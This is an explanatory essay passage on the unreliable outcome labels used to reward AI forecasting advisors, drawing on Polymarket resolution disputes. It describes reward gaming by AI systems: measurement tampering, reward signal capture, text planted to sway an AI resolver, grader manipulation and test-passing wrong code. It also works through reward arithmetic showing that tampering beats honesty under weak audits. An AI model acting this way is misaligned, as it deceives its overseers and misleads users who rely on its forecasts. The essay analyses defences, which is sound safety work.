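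The dispute over Strategy's bitcoin ended in such a vote. Polymarket can't override UMA, but it had told voters in a bulletin that a confirmation after the deadline didn't count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no". This may be a fair reading of the rules, but the company did sell bitcoin in May. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the sale would have lost, and an advisor trained on this label would be penalized for correct advice.

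The voters may also have bet on the answer. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The ten largest holders controlled more than half the votes in most disputes. These findings show a conflict of interest, but not how often it changed a result.

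In March 2025, a large token holder appears to have influenced the recorded outcome of a bet on Polymarket. People had put $7 million into a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed mineral deal. The market resolved "yes" although the two sides hadn't reached an agreement. According to *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a post on Web3 Is Going Just Great, a blog critical of the crypto industry, the holder swung the vote on how to resolve the market. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

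The evidence of manipulation is weaker in a July 2025 bet on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that users alleged manipulation when the bet first resolved "yes", and again when UMA changed the answer to "no". Nobody has proved either allegation, and there would have been a dispute even if every voter were honest, because people disagree about whether the outfit was a suit.

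Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets from the start of 2026 to early June, more than in all of 2025. A developer who uses these results as labels is partly training the advisor to predict how token holders vote.

### When the AI can reach the record

An AI system could interfere with a record to gain reward, just as a bettor could to win money. Arun distinguishes two ways this could happen. In *measurement tampering*, the AI changes what the developer's instruments show without changing the fact they are supposed to measure. The standard example is a thief who steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. In *reward signal capture*, AI systems take control of how rewards are calculated and given out.

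Tampering could earn an advisor a much larger reward than good advice. If the true chance of a strike is 70% and the reader starts at 40%, perfect honest advice earns 0.09 on average. An advisor that could get a strike recorded every time would move the reader to 100% and earn 0.36. Even if it could get strikes recorded in only half of the months without one, strikes would be recorded 85% of the time, and moving the reader to 85% would earn 0.20 on average.

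An advisor that can send emails or edit web pages has obvious opportunities to tamper with the recorded outcome. One that only writes text has fewer, but may still have some. If the developer publishes the page about the dockworkers, an AI resolver searching the web in July could find it and mistake it for a news report. The page could also contain text intended to influence the resolver.

Training can apparently teach a model to manipulate another model that grades it. For example, Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to imitate the judge's comments. This is only an analogy to altering the record of a real event, because the solver had no access to the stored answers or the scoring software.

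The AI may not need to tamper with the record if the measurement is a poor substitute for the fact. Arun imagines asking an AI which method of detecting hidden flaws in AI systems will work best. The developer measures this on test models with deliberately planted flaws, so the AI has a reason to recommend a method that works on the test models, even if that method misses real flaws. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write incorrect programs that passed its tests.

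Reward signal capture causes the most trouble on the questions where an accurate forecast would be most valuable. An AI asked whether AI systems will take control away from people might reason that, if they do, those systems will decide its reward, and so give the answer it expects them to prefer. Arun suggests limiting such forecasts to events that will resolve well before any takeover. Developers could also ask about early signs of a takeover, such as safeguards beginning to fail. These signs would have to appear well before anyone could take over the rewards, or the forecaster might already be trying to please whoever will control them next. Arun hasn't tested any of this.

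### What the defences leave open

The most obvious defence is to use several independent sources. Suppose a developer labels each outcome by following the majority of three sources, each wrong 5% of the time. Only about 0.7% of the labels are wrong if the sources' mistakes are unrelated, but the rate remains 5% if all three repeat the port authority's press release. In the Paris case, comparison with nearby stations made the jumps look suspicious, but the bets depended on a single station, and they still did after the move to Le Bourget.

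A backup source doesn't provide the same protection. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* describes contracts that name ISW's map as the main source and a rival map, DeepStateMap.Live, as the alternative if the first is unavailable. A falsified map is still available, so the contract doesn't switch to the alternative.

Polymarket plans to move new markets, tentatively on 2 November, to a system that can draw on UMA, the data provider Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This would help against false data only where the rules require the sources to agree. If the developer cancels every question on which the sources disagree, the cancellations can also introduce bias. More sources could not have settled whether an undisclosed sale by Strategy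 counted, even if they had all reported the sale accurately.

Fixing the resolution rules in advance prevents anyone from choosing an interpretation after seeing who would benefit, but the rules can still be unclear. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their AI checkers gave the top rating for clarity, and outside forecasters still rejected 12 of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A developer could ask several people how they would resolve each question under a few invented outcomes, such as a strike that starts before the deadline but is confirmed after it, and rewrite the question if they disagree. Even when the rules are clear, the recorded outcome can be wrong because the source is false. In the Myrnohrad case, a resolver who followed the map would have recorded an advance that hadn't happened.

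A resolver who can't see the forecasts has less opportunity to favour one of them. Hiding the forecasts also guards against unintentional bias, because someone who sees that a trusted advisor said 95% may stop looking once the first search result agrees. It isn't enough if the resolver has placed a bet, so the developer also needs to exclude anyone with a stake. Neither precaution would have prevented the false temperature readings, and a resolver who sees no forecasts can still overlook a strike at a small port.

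Audits can find such mistakes later. The developer might recheck a random 10% of labels after six months, when corrections have come in, and recalculate the rewards. Even if 100 sampled labels were all correct, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Checking suspicious cases finds more errors per hour than random checks, but a developer who checks only unusually large rewards will correct errors that helped the advisor and miss those that hurt it.

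Audits alone are a weak deterrent to tampering. Suppose auditors check 10% of cases and always discover the truth. The advisor that makes every record show a strike still averages about 0.32 points, compared with 0.09 for honesty. It has to falsify only 30% of the records, so the audit catches it in just 3% of cases. Each discovery would therefore need a penalty of nearly 8 points for honesty to score better, although no page can score more than 1 point. A penalty that large would also be unfair if the auditor couldn't distinguish tampering from an ordinary mistake, and it could teach the advisor to tamper in ways that audits don't detect.

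Some errors come to light too late for any practical audit to catch. A check of Enron's 1998 earnings in 1999 would have confirmed the original figures, which were corrected only later. By the time an outcome is corrected, the advisor has already learned from the wrong reward. Undoing this properly may require restoring an earlier copy of the model and repeating the training.

Another precaution is to leave out questions whose answers are easy to change. A few minutes of warm air at one sensor can determine a day's high temperature. The jump on 15 April raised that day's high by about 3°C but would have changed the month's average daily high by only 0.1°C.

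Polymarket has used averaging to protect its short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices. According to Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine*, an Italian news report, researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University had examined about two months of bitcoin bets. They found unusually large orders on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, followed by quick price reversals. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in periods they classified as probably manipulated. They didn't prove intent, or that the people who placed the orders also held the winning bets. The price really did move, so the record was accurate and any manipulation would have been of the event itself.

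In August 2026, Polymarket replaced the price at a single instant with an average over 30 or 60 seconds. Manipulating the result is still possible, but it costs more because the price must be kept distorted for longer. Leaving questions that are open to manipulation out of training avoids the problem, but it gives the advisor less practice on subjects its readers may ask about. Such questions can also be hard to identify beforehand. An edit concerning one intersection, on a Ukrainian front line hundreds of miles long, apparently decided the Myrnohrad bet.

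Finally, the developer can keep the advisor away from the scoring system. The scoring would run on separate machines, the advisor would be unable to contact sources, and its pages would stay unpublished until the questions had resolved. This prevents the most direct forms of measurement tampering while the separation holds, but it does not prevent problems caused by bettors, ambiguous rules or careless resolvers. The advisor could also still learn the resolver's habits through the rewards. If both use the same underlying model, the advisor may be especially good at predicting the resolver's mistakes, because it would tend to make the same ones.
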